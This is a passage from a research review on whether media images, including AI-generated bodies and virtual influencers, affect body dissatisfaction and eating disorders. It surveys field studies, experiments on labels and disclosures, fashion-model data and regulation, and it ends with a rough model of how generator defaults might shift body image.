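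The girls may also have influenced one another. *Social network media exposure and adolescent eating pathology in Fiji* (Becker, 2011) reports that adolescents whose friends had more media exposure were more likely to have high scores for eating problems (odds ratio 1.60), even after adjusting for their own exposure. ("Social network" here means a circle of friends.) If ideals spread this way, comparing girls who watch a lot of television with classmates who watch little will understate its effect, because the classmates pick up the same ideals at school. It would also be harder to separate the influence of media from that of peers, as Ferguson and other sceptics do.

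### Television in Nicaragua

The research from Nicaragua's Caribbean coast is more rigorous, although most of it measures which bodies people find attractive. The government was extending the electricity grid there, so some villages had television while similar ones nearby did not. Magazines were unavailable and few people had internet access, so television viewing was a good measure of nearly all the media people saw.

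For *Television Consumption Drives Perceptions of Female Body Attractiveness* (2020), Boothroyd, Jucker and colleagues asked people in seven villages to rate 50 photographs of women with known BMIs, and analysed 299 people's ratings. Those who had watched more television in the past week preferred thinner women, after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and education. Watching about 3.4 hours a week, rather than an hour or less, was associated with preferring a body roughly one BMI point thinner. Four more years of schooling was associated with a similar difference, perhaps because older pupils had to live in larger towns. One exception to the pattern was a village that had had electricity for six years, where residents preferred bodies about as large as those preferred in a nearby village without television.

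The researchers had planned to follow one village before and after it got mains electricity, which would have been a better test. The installation was delayed, and they could retest only 12 people there. In another village they tested 31 people two or three times over three years. These people tended to prefer thinner women at times when they had watched more television, but the link was significant (*p* < 0.05) only when the model adjusted for ethnicity (*p* = 0.067 without that adjustment). Most of them watched television only when travelling, so something else about the towns they visited could have changed their preferences.

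To test cause directly, Boothroyd and colleagues ran an experiment with 71 villagers who had little access to television. For about 15 minutes, the villagers chose their favourites from pairs of photographs showing either thin or plus-size fashion models. Before and after, they adjusted a computer-generated woman to show their ideal female body. Afterwards, the average ideal was about 1.8 BMI points lower among those who had seen thin models than among those who had seen plus-size models (*d* = 0.49). (One table in the paper swaps the two groups' averages.) This is good evidence that pictures can shift ideals in people who see few of them, but the researchers didn't test how long the shift lasted.

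Evidence on how Nicaraguan women feel about their own bodies is weaker. Thornborrow, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Sociocultural drivers of body image and eating disorder risk*, studied 62 women in three villages. Average body dissatisfaction was 12.4 in the village with little television and about 17 in the other two, a difference just short of significance (*p* = 0.054). Scores for disordered eating did not differ significantly. Weight could explain part of the gap in dissatisfaction, because heavier women tended to be more dissatisfied across the whole sample, and women in one of the villages with more television had an average BMI of 26.8, compared with 23.4 in the village with little. When the women designed their ideal bodies, those who watched more television did not make them thinner overall, though women who often watched American programmes gave them smaller waists.

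By 2022, social media had reached the region. *Assessing associations amongst body dissatisfaction, eating disorder symptoms and sociocultural influences* (Andres, Thornborrow and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 122 adolescents, who reported averaging 22.5 hours a week on social media and 6.4 watching television. Feeling pressure from family, friends and the media predicted body dissatisfaction better than internalising media ideals did. Boys were more dissatisfied than girls, the reverse of the usual Western pattern.

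The Nicaraguan findings may not apply everywhere. The review *Influence of aesthetic beauty models on body image in indigenous communities* describes research with the Qom people of Argentina that found no robust link between media exposure and body ideals or dissatisfaction. Qom interviewees attributed more influence to peers, family and health workers.

### Cutting back on social media

Researchers can more easily ask people to spend less time on social media than make them see more idealised bodies for months. In *Reducing Social Media Use Improves Appearance and Weight Esteem in Youth With Emotional Distress* (2023), Thai and colleagues recruited 220 Canadian students aged 17 to 25 who used social media for at least two hours a day and had symptoms of anxiety or depression. They asked a randomly chosen half to limit their use to an hour a day for three weeks. That half averaged 78 minutes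 a day, compared with 188 in the control group. The reduced-use group's ratings of their own appearance rose by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, a small improvement.

In *Out of the loop*, Smith, Mills and Samson (2024) asked about half of 66 young women to stay off social media completely for a week. Those who took the break became more satisfied with their bodies than the control group, and the benefit was greater the more a woman had internalised the thin ideal. The effect was large for this kind of research, but with about 33 women in each group, the margin of error on a simple comparison would be about half a standard deviation either way.

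Participants always know whether they have given up social media. Many people have read that it is bad for them, so they may expect to feel better without it and answer accordingly. The picture experiments have the same problem of demand characteristics, but it may be worse here because participants have to remember the aim of the study every day to comply.

Psychologists also disagree about how to combine such trials. Ferguson pooled 27 social media experiments in *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health* (2024). The average effect was *d* = 0.09, not significantly different from zero, and he concluded that the experiments don't show that social media harms mental health. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who argue that it does, objected that he had combined very different studies, including some in which people took breaks of a day or less. Someone who quits social media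 for a day may mainly feel bored or cut off, and any benefit may take longer to appear.

Thrul and colleagues then reanalysed the reduction trials by how long the breaks lasted. Breaks shorter than a week made people feel worse, by about 0.17 standard deviations, while those lasting a week or more made them feel better by about the same amount. If both results are real, averaging them hides two opposite effects. But researchers who divide studies after seeing the results can often find a cutoff that produces a pattern, so new trials should compare short and long breaks directly. Few of these trials measured body image, so the dispute is also mostly about mood and well-being.

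Even a clear benefit from cutting back on social media would be hard to attribute to seeing fewer idealised bodies. People who cut back also see less news, fewer arguments and fewer comments on their own pictures. They stay up late less often and spend the time on something else. A better test would keep people's time online the same and replace only some of the bodies they see.

### Does body dissatisfaction lead to eating disorders?

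Body dissatisfaction predicts later eating disorders. *Risk factors for onset of eating disorders* (Stice, Marti and Durant, 2011) followed 496 adolescent girls for eight years. Roughly the most dissatisfied quarter were about four times as likely as the others to develop an eating disorder, though most of them did not.

Body dissatisfaction may not be the best predictor of who will develop an eating disorder. A 2026 abstract on Stanford's *Eric Stice* page describes "overvaluation of weight and shape" as a better predictor of eating disorders of any kind. Overvaluation means basing one's worth largely on one's body. A woman can think she is too heavy without judging her worth by her weight.

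Even with a fourfold difference in risk, a small rise in dissatisfaction would produce only a small percentage rise in eating disorders. Suppose dissatisfaction causes the whole difference, and a new influence permanently makes every girl 0.1 standard deviations more dissatisfied. The share above the old threshold for the top quarter would rise from 25% to about 28%. If girls above that threshold had four times the risk of the others, the number of eating disorders would rise by about 6%. That would be a serious increase in a large population, but too small for almost any of the studies described here to detect.

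The difference is probably not entirely causal. Dislike of one's body can be an early symptom of an eating disorder, in which case it would predict the illness without causing it. Genes and temperament may also contribute to both. Prevention trials offer better evidence on cause because they try to change the risk factor. Stice, Rohde and Gau report that a brief programme seemed to offset the risk from the strongest predictor in their sample, and they identify pursuit of the thin ideal as part of one route to eating problems. But such a programme changes how people think about the ideal without changing the pictures they see.

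### What would show that media exposure is a cause?

Risk-factor researchers call something a "variable risk factor" if it can change and it precedes and predicts an illness. They call it causal only if changing it changes the rate of illness. Some of the panel studies support calling media exposure a variable risk factor for disordered eating, though the within-person results are mixed. No study has shown that it is a causal risk factor for eating disorders themselves, and the one long randomised trial of thin-ideal pictures found no average effect even on milder outcomes. The evidence for an effect on body ideals is stronger, because the experiment and the surveys in Nicaragua had consistent results.

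More or larger surveys of the usual kind won't settle the question. A bigger sample reduces random error but doesn't account for why some people see more idealised bodies than others. Most surveys also measure hours of television or social media, so a girl who watches cookery videos counts the same as one who watches fitness models for as long.

A modern version of the magazine trial could avoid both problems. With participants' consent, researchers could use a browser extension or a cooperating platform for a year to randomly vary body sizes in some of the pictures people see, then measure body image and eating for several years afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations, they would need about 1,600 people in each group, roughly 15 times as many as in the magazine trial.

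## Do AI-generated images affect viewers differently, and do labels help?

Most of the media experiments so far used pictures of real people. Since 2023, a handful have used generated people, mostly virtual influencers. They suggest that generated women make viewers feel about as bad as real women do, and that telling viewers the women are generated does little to prevent this. But these few experiments leave some important comparisons untested.

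### Why it might or might not matter that nobody has that body

One of two opposing predictions in *#VirtualInfluencer* (Popa, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, is that viewers will discount a generated body. People compare themselves with others partly to find out how they measure up, and a body that nobody has is useless for this. A woman might still react at first, because comparison is often automatic, but earlier research suggests that people can correct themselves once they learn that a comparison is irrelevant. Figures that look almost human also tend to strike people as eerie, and viewers who feel this may not want to look like them.

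The second prediction is that viewers will compare themselves anyway. Popa cites research in which people compared themselves even with shop mannequins, which are obviously not real people. Someone scrolling through a feed may also not make the effort to correct an automatic reaction. Brooke Bennett suggested to Axios that even viewers who aren't fooled may worry about other people's expectations.

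Generated images of bodies could do more harm than photographs of real ones, because a generator can produce a waist that no living model has. Researchers therefore need to find out whether generated images affect viewers differently from photographs when viewers don't know the images' origin, and whether knowing it changes their reaction.

### Real and generated women in matched pictures

*Psychology experiment compares how real and computer-generated influencers affect women across adulthood* (Dolan, 2026) describes the most careful comparison so far, by Hangrui Tian, Jennifer Harriger and colleagues at Pepperdine University. They collected 30 Instagram pictures of AI-generated women and paired each with a picture of a little-known real influencer with similar colouring, pose and amount of bare skin. Eight students rated how well each woman fitted conventional beauty ideals, how human she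 looked and how typical the picture was of Instagram. The team kept the 20 AI-generated women with the best ratings, along with their real counterparts.

The participants were 303 American women aged 18 to 74. Those who saw influencers of either kind were modestly more dissatisfied with their bodies than those who saw pictures of homes. Neither kind seemed to change how women felt about their faces or how interested they were in cosmetic surgery. Older and younger women reacted similarly.

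The team preregistered the experiment and told participants that it was about social media, mood and well-being. Participants didn't learn that some of the influencers were computer-generated, so the result applies to viewers who have no particular reason to doubt a picture. The experiment didn't test whether viewers would discount a body they knew was artificial.

The close matching makes the comparison fair, but it also makes a large difference unlikely. If two pictures show similar women in similar poses and the viewer doesn't know which one is real, she has little reason to react differently. Generated influencers might also be worse because their bodies are more extreme than those of real influencers, and matching removes that difference.

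The study could also have missed a moderate difference. With about 100 women in each group, the margin of error on a simple comparison of the two influencer groups would be about 0.28 standard deviations either way. That margin is nearly as large as the average effect of idealised pictures in social media experiments (0.31).

### Does it help to know?

*Filtering Trust* (2026), published in the *International Journal of Eating Disorders*, randomly divided 296 women who regularly used social media into two groups. Both groups viewed and rated ten AI-generated Instagram pictures of female content creators, but only one group learned that AI was used to make them. Body satisfaction fell in both groups on each of two measures (*p* < 0.001). The declines did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.117 and *p* = 0.693).

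No group saw any other pictures, so, as in the Barcelona experiment, the fall in satisfaction can't be attributed to the images alone. The experiment also doesn't show whether photographs of real influencers would have lowered satisfaction more, less or by the same amount.

The comparison between informed and uninformed women is sounder, because the researchers assigned the information at random. The informed women also lost more trust in technology (*p* = 0.010), so they evidently took in the message. But the experiment, with 148 women in each group, could have missed a partial benefit. If satisfaction normally fell by 0.3 standard deviations and the information halved the fall, the experiment would detect the difference only about half the time, assuming a correlation of 0.8 between scores before and after viewing. It would almost certainly have detected the effect if the information had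 prevented the whole fall. Some of the uninformed women may also have recognised the pictures as AI-generated, which would make the two groups more alike than the researchers intended.

Popa had already found something similar with 299 white women in the United Kingdom, aged 26 to 41. The women saw either a very human-looking virtual influencer or a less human-looking one, with or without a disclaimer that she was not a real person. The more human-looking influencer lowered women's satisfaction with their appearance, partly because they compared themselves with her more. The disclaimer didn't reduce these effects. Perhaps viewers react to how human a figure looks, whether or not she is real, although a more lifelike character may also be more attractive.

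A third experiment, reported in *Disclosures and literacy as determinants of AI-influencer recognition and well-being* (2026), gave some young adults a disclosure that an influencer was AI-generated, some a short lesson about such influencers, some both and some neither. The disclosure and the lesson each helped people recognise the influencer as artificial, but knowing she was artificial did not prevent harmful comparison, which was associated with lower well-being.

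People who felt they knew more after the lesson reported higher well-being. That could be a benefit of the lesson, but the researchers couldn't assign people to feel knowledgeable, and people who are confident about one thing may just be happier in general.

### Experiments that point in different directions

The best evidence that people partly discount a body they know is artificial comes from a 2023 experiment that Dolan also describes. Viewers who saw either a real or a virtual influencer became more anxious about their looks than a control group, but the real influencer had a stronger effect and prompted more comparison. Unlike Tian's team, the researchers told participants at the start that the virtual influencer was computer-generated. However, each group saw only one influencer, so the difference may have come from the two women themselves, for example if the real one was prettier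 or thinner.

In *Unveiling the dark side of influencer marketing*, Barari (2023) found nearly the opposite. Software analysed followers' responses to Instagram posts by 40 real and virtual influencers, and the negative effect on well-being appeared larger for the virtual ones. But people choose whom to follow, so the two kinds of influencer may attract followers who already differ in mood. Barari then ran an experiment in which 412 people saw a real influencer, a virtual one or neither. The experiment linked the influencers' effect on well-being to the fear of missing out. The posts promoted beauty products, but a viewer who fears missing out isn't necessarily unhappy with her body.

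*Examining How Viewing AI-Images Affects Body Dissatisfaction in Female College Students* (Kaplan, 2025), a master's thesis at Georgia Southern University, found no significant effect. Each of the 125 students saw pictures of either celebrities, AI-generated celebrities, travel scenes or AI-generated travel scenes. With about 31 students in each group, a simple comparison of two groups would have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of 0.31. The result is therefore compatible with AI-generated celebrities being either harmless or as harmful as real ones.

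The simplest reading of these results is that generated bodies affect people slightly less than real ones, or just as much. To find out which, researchers would need to show one group pictures of real women and another group matched pictures of generated women, then tell half of each group that the pictures are AI-generated and the other half that they are real. Telling some viewers that real women are AI-generated would separate the effect of what people believe from the effect of what they see.

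### Children and AI versions of themselves

*Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development*, a 2025 survey of 302 Mexican children aged 6 to 12, reports the largest association in this literature, though it concerns AI-generated images of the children themselves rather than generators' default body types. Exposure to generative AI correlated with body satisfaction at −0.42, accounting for about 18% of the variation. On a four-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.0 among the children with the least exposure and 2.1 among those with the most. By comparison, the pooled correlation between social media use and body dissatisfaction in older groups is only 0.14.

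These children were mostly looking at altered versions of themselves, made with beauty filters and avatar apps. A filtered selfie can lead a child to compare her face with a better-looking copy, which may affect her more than a picture of someone else would. The exposure score also included how much children liked and identified with the AI version. Children who dislike their looks may well prefer the copy, so part of the correlation could come from how the researchers measured exposure.

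All the children used such apps at least weekly, so the survey had no comparison with children who never used them. The researchers did not record BMI, puberty or overall screen time, any of which could affect both app use and satisfaction. Children were more satisfied with their bodies when their parents supervised and discussed their AI use more (*r* = 0.31), but involved parents may help in many other ways. The survey is a good reason to run an experiment on AI self-portraits.

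### Can people tell?

Labels would matter less if viewers could already recognise artificial bodies. In *Perceptions of A.I.-Enhanced Bodies*, Flores Bravo and Ramenzoni showed 24 people in their twenties photographs of real men and women and asked them to judge whether each body was AI-enhanced. Some photographs were unaltered. The researchers had edited others with an AI tool or an ordinary editing app, following instructions such as "flatten the stomach" or "increase biceps".

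| Photographs | Correct answers, by group of viewers and sex of the person shown |
|---|---|
| AI-enhanced | 83–99% |
| Unaltered | 50–76% |
| Edited with an ordinary app | 31–60% |

The first row overstates how well participants could detect AI edits, because some were suspicious of every picture. Women correctly identified 91% of the AI-enhanced pictures of women, but they also got half of the unaltered ones wrong. The AI edits were also easy to spot because they were exaggerated. The poor results for the ordinary app are harder to interpret, because participants had to call each picture AI-enhanced or unenhanced, and neither answer quite fits a picture that someone edited by hand.

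*Altered Images* describes an experiment in which more than half of viewers failed to notice whitened teeth and smoothed skin, and people who believed that retouching was common were no better at finding it. The experiment used altered photographs, so it doesn't show how well people recognise someone who is entirely generated. Viewers may not consider that a person could be artificial. Popa cites a 2022 survey in which only 38.6% of people knew that virtual influencers existed, though the figure is probably higher now.

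### What labels do

Campaigners and researchers first proposed labels for retouched photographs, hoping that women would stop comparing themselves with bodies they knew to be false. For *Labelling fashion magazine advertisements* (2018), Marika Tiggemann and colleagues showed 340 female students 15 advertisements featuring thin, attractive models. They assigned the students at random to one of five conditions:

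- no label
- a general notice of digital alteration
- a warning that such pictures might make women feel bad about themselves
- a statement that the model was underweight
- a picture of a paintbrush

Overall, the students became more dissatisfied with their bodies, and none of the labels significantly reduced this effect. The warning and the statement about the model's weight also increased comparison and made the advertisements seem more realistic, although labels are meant to reduce both.

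Labels don't seem to fail mainly because viewers overlook them. In *Reality check*, Bury, Tiggemann and Slater (2013) tracked the eyes of 60 women looking at fashion advertisements and found that they noticed the labels. When a label named a body part, some recordings suggested that women looked at that part after reading the label, so a label could draw attention to the feature it warns about. However, the groups did not differ in how much they looked at any area of the body.

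Reviews of the research also give little support for disclaimers. A 2022 review cited by Dolan concluded that simple disclaimers do not reliably protect women's body satisfaction. A newer scoping review by Marius Mauer and Meda Mucundorfeanu, described by Babeș-Bolyai University, covered 59 studies of seven kinds of intervention. It found that disclaimers had weak or inconsistent effects and were sometimes associated with more concern about appearance. Body-positive messages and side-by-side comparisons of edited and unedited pictures had better results. Scoping reviews map the available research and usually do not average effect sizes, so this ranking is only a rough guide.

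In the dissertation *Beyond the Label*, Mauer (2026) reports that labels also failed in a German experiment with retouched influencer pictures. In focus groups, young Germans and Romanians said they knew that influencers retouched their pictures but compared themselves with them anyway. They also tended to think social media affected other people more than themselves. Mauer suggests that viewers may need to see a label many times before it works, which single-session experiments can't test. The dissertation also cites a few studies in which labels did reduce harm.

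Labels may be better suited to correcting false beliefs about events than to changing body ideals. Much of the concern about AI-generated pictures is that people will take them as evidence of events that never happened. *Labeling AI-generated media online* tested warning labels on misleading pictures of this kind with 7,579 Americans. Learning that a photograph of an explosion is fake gives a viewer a reason to stop believing the explosion happened, but a viewer can learn that a slim woman in a picture is fake and still have the same idea of what counts as attractive.

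The more promising methods are hard to apply to AI-generated images of people. Dolan describes an experiment in which young women saw an enhanced Instagram picture beside the original, with a disclaimer. They became less accepting of thin ideals and of cosmetic surgery for social reasons. *The “ideal versus real” social media posts increase female adults’ body appreciation* (2026) also found a benefit from such pairs, in an experiment with 265 women. But an AI-generated image of a woman has no unedited original. A platform could show a photograph of a real woman instead, though nobody seems to have tested whether that would work.

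Another option is to label the real pictures. In the scoping review, labels certifying that a picture was free of retouching had more favourable effects than disclaimers. Such labels might become more useful as generated people become harder to distinguish from real ones. But they could backfire on a picture of a very thin model by confirming that someone really looks like that.

### What the law requires

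The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide image generators to mark their output in a way that software can detect. It also requires anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work to disclose that it is artificial. These rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, although lawmakers agreed to give generators already on the market a few extra months to add the marks.

Neither duty guarantees that viewers will see a label on an image of an invented person. Viewers won't know about a machine-readable mark unless a platform detects it and tells them. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles *existing* people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. A generated fitness model may not resemble anyone in particular, so it is unclear whether this rule requires the person running her account to disclose anything.

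Laws on retouching have a similar gap, because a rule about changing a body does not obviously apply to one that was artificial from the start. Mauer describes France as the first country to require labels on retouched commercial photographs. Norway requires a standard label on any promotional post, including those by influencers, in which someone has digitally changed a body's shape, size or skin. In 2025, New York State passed a law that addresses artificial people more directly, requiring advertisers to disclose the "synthetic performers" they knowingly use.

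According to Axios, Meta lets users label their posts as AI-generated and sometimes adds a label itself, while TikTok encourages creators to label AI-generated content and may also do it for them. Axios still found unlabelled bodies on social media that were likely AI-generated. Unreliable labelling could itself mislead viewers, because people who get used to seeing labels may assume that any unlabelled body is real.

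Labels can be worth requiring even if they don't protect body image, because they tell customers whether the person praising a diet product is real and make it easier to hold advertisers to account. The experiments are evidence only against relying on labels as a health measure.

### Influencers are not default outputs

Nearly all of these experiments used pictures chosen for their appeal. Tian and colleagues kept the pictures of generated women who best fitted beauty ideals and looked most human and most typical of Instagram. These pictures came from virtual influencer accounts, whose owners design an attractive character and publish the pictures that turn out well. Kaplan used celebrities, and the women in *Filtering Trust* were made-up content creators.

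The woman in a generator's default picture of a nurse or a commuter is less glamorous than a virtual influencer. She may be slim, but she isn't posing in a bikini or presenting herself as someone to imitate. Viewers would probably compare themselves with her less, so the immediate effect of a default picture is probably smaller than that of a virtual influencer. A slow shift in what looks normal depends less on glamour. Devine and colleagues found signs of such a shift even with plain computer-generated figures.

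No published experiment seems to have shown viewers unselected pictures from neutral prompts, or changed the mix of body sizes in a set of generated people to match the population. The closest study, *Designed to Inspire or to Compare?* (Lin and Bi, 2026), showed 174 American women simulated posts by virtual influencers with different body shapes and signs of wealth. Body shape and wealth together influenced how far the women internalised the ideal. Differences in comparison became clearer when the researchers took into account how anxious the women were about others judging their looks. If a luxurious setting changes how women respond to a thin body, results from influencer posts may not apply to the same body in an ordinary setting.

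A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could generate images of a few hundred everyday people from neutral prompts and show one group of viewers all of them. A second group would see the same people with their body sizes changed to match the population, and a third would see the same scenes without people. If the first two sets of images differed in their effect on body satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations, about 390 viewers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

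## How much could generator defaults add to what people already see?

The harm from a thin default depends on what people would have seen instead. If a clothes shop stops photographing a very slim model and generates an equally slim woman, its customers see the same kind of body as before. If a hospital generates slim patients for a leaflet that used to show photographs of real patients, its readers see thinner people than they did before. If a blogger generates a person instead of using a picture of a landscape, readers see a body they otherwise wouldn't have seen.

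### What would a generated model replace?

We have good evidence on the bodies people already see in fashion. In *Cultural evolution of beauty standards*, Boucherie, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compiled 793,199 records of modelling work from 2000 to 2024, covering runway shows, advertisements, magazine covers and fashion spreads. The records include models' body measurements, which mostly come from the models or their agencies.

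The typical female model hardly changed in that time. She was about 177–178 cm tall, with a waist of 60–61 cm and hips of 88–89 cm (Dolan, 2026, *New research shows fashion's "plus-size" models are still smaller than the average*). Body sizes became more varied, with the standard deviation of hip size rising from about 2 cm to 4 cm. But the middle half of models stayed within the same narrow range, so the extra variety came from a few much larger women. For example, if 99 models' hips have a standard deviation of 2 cm, adding one model with hips 30 cm larger than their average raises it to about 3.6 cm. Plus-size models (US dress size 12 or above) went from almost none in 2011 to about 1% in 2024.

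Few of the records gave a model's weight, so the researchers estimated body fat from height and waist, using a measure called relative fat mass. For women, the formula is:

body fat (%) = 76 − 20 × (height / waist)

A woman 177.5 cm tall with a 60.5 cm waist scores about 17%. The study's preprint, *Cultural evolution of human beauty standards* (2025), reports average scores of 18.4% for female models based in the United States and 38.5% for American women aged 16 to 29. This gap of about 20 points has not narrowed in two decades. If young women's scores follow a bell curve with the reported standard deviation of 6.6 points, only about one in 900 is as lean as the average model. Agencies may understate waist sizes, but adding 5 cm to the waist in the example raises the score by only 4.5 points. In the Technical University of Denmark's announcement of the study, Boucherie says that even plus-size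 models are smaller than the average American woman.

The study counts jobs rather than views, so a runway show for a few hundred guests has the same weight as a national advertising campaign. Runway work makes up more than half of the records. However, average measurements were also stable in advertisements and on magazine covers, which far more people see. The data on men are more limited, but male models stayed lean and muscular throughout.

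The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) ruled against Marks & Spencer, Next and Zara within eight months for advertisements that made real models look unhealthily thin. A generated woman in such an advertisement could easily be no thinner than the model she replaces. She could even be larger, since audits mostly find that generated people are slim to average rather than underweight.

Generated pictures could make more difference when the subject is an ordinary person. Most American adults are overweight or obese, so a school or hospital that photographs its own staff will usually show a wider range of bodies than a generator does. But many organisations bought stock photographs before they generated pictures, and the audits did not compare stock models with generated people. If stock models are nearly as slim, the change will be small here too.

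The fashion study is also relevant to developers who want to change a default. Adding an occasional very large person to a stream of thin ones would raise a generator's score on a measure of diversity, but the typical body it shows would stay the same. Adding such people only within some ethnic groups would also repeat a pattern in fashion, where Boucherie and colleagues found that since 2017, the odds of being plus-size have been about 4.5 times higher for non-white models than for white ones.

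A minimum size has a similar limitation. After Milan Fashion Week banned models with a BMI below 18.5 in 2006, models' average body fat there rose by about half a percentage point compared with other fashion capitals. At the 25th percentile of body fat, the rise was about 1.3 points. A 2017 French law that required a medical certificate but set no minimum BMI had no detectable effect. The Milan rule closed only a small part of the 20-point gap because it mainly affected the thinnest models.

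### How many of the bodies people see are generated?

Nobody seems to have measured this. The closest figures come from a stock library and from political posts, and neither counts bodies.

The photographer Robert Kneschke counted 313 million AI images and 342 million photographs in the stock library Adobe Stock in April 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). The AI share was therefore about 48%, up from 2.5% two years earlier. Adobe disputes the percentage. Even if the percentage is right, it measures what customers can buy rather than what the public sees, and a picture that nobody buys has almost no viewers. Many of the images also show no people.

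*Synthetic Politics* (2025) comes closer to measuring what circulates. It classed about 12% of the images in posts on X about the 2024 US election as AI-generated. A tenth of the users who shared such images accounted for 80% of them, so the number a person saw probably depended heavily on whom they followed. Political images also tend to show politicians, and the people writing the prompts want those politicians' bodies to be recognisable.

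Detection errors make these shares hard to interpret. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) checked its image detector on 170 AI images and 170 others. The detector missed about a third of the AI images and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the others. When AI images are rare, such a detector overestimates their share, because it wrongly flags more images than it misses. If 5% of the images in a feed were generated, it would correctly flag about 3% of all the images and wrongly flag about 10%, for an apparent share of 13%. It would underestimate the AI share only if the true share exceeded about 24%.

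There is no comparable figure for advertising. The Technical University of Munich describes a study of more than 16 billion ad impressions (single showings of an advertisement) from 7,000 advertisers, some of whom used an AI tool to make their ads. It shows that companies run generated ads on a large scale, but not what share of all ads are generated or how many of those show people. The ads that attracted the most clicks were AI-generated ones that consumers thought were human-made. Advertisers therefore have a reason to choose generated pictures that don't look generated, which will make generated ads harder to count in the future.

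### Cases in the news

Fashion companies have used generated people for several years. KRDO, an American broadcaster, reports that Mango used an entirely AI-generated model in a campaign for teenage girls' clothes in July 2024. In August 2025, American *Vogue* carried a Guess advertisement with a blonde model generated by the agency Seraphinne Vallora.

H&M made digital copies of 30 real models, with their consent. If a copy has the same body as the woman it replaces, the picture doesn't make the bodies people see any thinner. Levi's proposed using generated models to show more varied bodies. In PBS's *AI generated models shake up the fashion industry and raise concerns*, Sara Ziff, a former model who founded an advocacy group for fashion workers, argues that companies should celebrate diverse people instead of showing "an avatar who is diverse". Her objection is about who gets the work and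 the recognition, and viewers might still benefit from seeing a larger avatar.

Other cases involve fitness and weight loss. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fitness Instructors Mislead Consumers with Unrealistic Claims* (2026) describes British advertisements in which AI-generated instructors promoted implausible results. In August 2026, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle found more than 11 TikTok accounts, all linked to a fitness app, with AI-generated clips of women who appeared to have lost a lot of weight. According to Polskie Radio's *Fake AI 'weight-loss transformations' flood social media* (2026), the Polish Press Agency found similar posts on Instagram, including one with 7.4 million views. None of those posts carried an AI label. In October, Dupré's *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products* (2026) described TikTok advertisements that used synthetic women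 in tears to promote apps for people taking weight-loss drugs.

SmarterArticles' *AI Models and Body Image* (2026) summarises a BBC report of 4 October 2026. Mia Perumal, a 19-year-old student who has recovered from an eating disorder, told the BBC that very thin generated people had multiplied in her feeds over the past year. She said she had seen girls as young as 12 commenting to ask how to get such a body. These girls apparently thought the pictures showed real people, or at least that the bodies were attainable.

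These reports are good evidence that generated bodies circulate and that some reach very large audiences. They can't show how common such bodies are, because the journalists went looking for examples and didn't count everything else in the same feeds. On a hypothetical platform where people watched ten billion clips a day, even 7.4 million views would be less than 0.1% of one day's viewing. Perumal's account would also make sense if a recommendation system had learned that she stops to look at such pictures.

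### Default, request or recommendation?

Most of these cases are also weak evidence about defaults. Someone who makes a false weight-loss clip wants a thin body at the end of it, so a generator whose default matched the population would produce the same clip. Some of the clips didn't start from a generated body. Deutsche Welle traced several to videos by real fitness creators, and a Polish research institute reports that some advertisers had swapped the creators' faces. An Axios reporter got a convincing result from ChatGPT, but she had asked it to slim down a photograph of her.

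Some prompts ask for beauty but leave body size open. In 2024, The Washington Post asked Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion for a "beautiful woman", and every picture showed a thin woman. A developer could vary the bodies a generator produces for that prompt without overriding anything the user specified.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a thin body was a default or a choice. Seraphinne Vallora's founders said their technology was "not advanced enough" to generate larger models. Dazed's *This image of a curve model walking the runway was created using AI* disputes this, citing designers who had been making larger digital models for about five years. The founders also said they post the images that start conversations and bring in clients. If clients prefer thin models, the agency will keep supplying them even if its software improves.

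Recommendation systems then determine who sees the pictures. Suppose 5% of the available clips show thin generated bodies, and the system is four times as likely to show one viewer each of these clips as each of the others. They will make up 20 / (20 + 95), or about 17%, of what she sees. Another viewer of the same platform may see almost none, even though the generator's default is the same for both.

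Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes interviews with 31 British adults with a current or past eating disorder. Many had gone to social media for mental health support and found it, but the platforms also kept showing them weight-loss videos and posts about beauty. Some blocked accounts and reported advertisements in response. The university cautions in *How social media draws vulnerable users back to eating disorder content* that the interviews don't establish that social media causes eating disorders or relapses. But they suggest that the people most likely to be harmed may see far more of this material than the average user.

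Each source of thin bodies needs its own remedy. Developers can change defaults, and advertising regulators can act on misleading requests. Platforms control recommendations and can act without changes to an image generator. After the reports about weight-loss clips, TikTok removed the videos, while Meta restricted such material to adults and stopped recommending it.

### A rough estimate

A simple formula can show which facts matter most:

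lasting shift = *s* × *t* × *d* × *f*

Here *s* is the share of the bodies people see that are generated, and *t* is how much thinner those bodies are than the ones they replace, on a scale where 0 means the same size and 1 means a difference as great as that between the idealised and comparison pictures in a typical experiment. The short-term effect, *d*, is in standard deviations of body dissatisfaction, and *f* is the fraction of that effect that lasts.

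The table shows two scenarios. All the inputs are assumptions, although the short-term effect is close to the average found in social media experiments. The last row also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, that everyone's score shifts by the same amount, and that 10% of people start above a clinical threshold.

| | Small effect | Large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewed bodies that are generated (*s*) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
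| How much thinner they are than what they replace (*t*) | 0.3 | 1 |
| Short-term effect (*d*) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fraction that lasts (*f*) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | 0.0018 | 0.15 |
| Share above the threshold afterwards | 10.03% | 12.9% |

In a population of a million, about 300 more people would score above the questionnaire's threshold in the first scenario and 29,000 more in the second. A score above the threshold is not a diagnosis.

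The two shifts differ by a factor of 83. Most of this comes from a tenfold difference in persistence (*f*), the input with the weakest evidence. The one long trial of thin-ideal pictures, which gave girls a magazine subscription, found no average effect after 15 months, so *f* could be zero. It could also exceed 1 if the effects of repeated viewing build up. Changing only *f* from 1 to 0.1 in the second scenario would lower the share above the threshold from 12.9% to about 10.3%.

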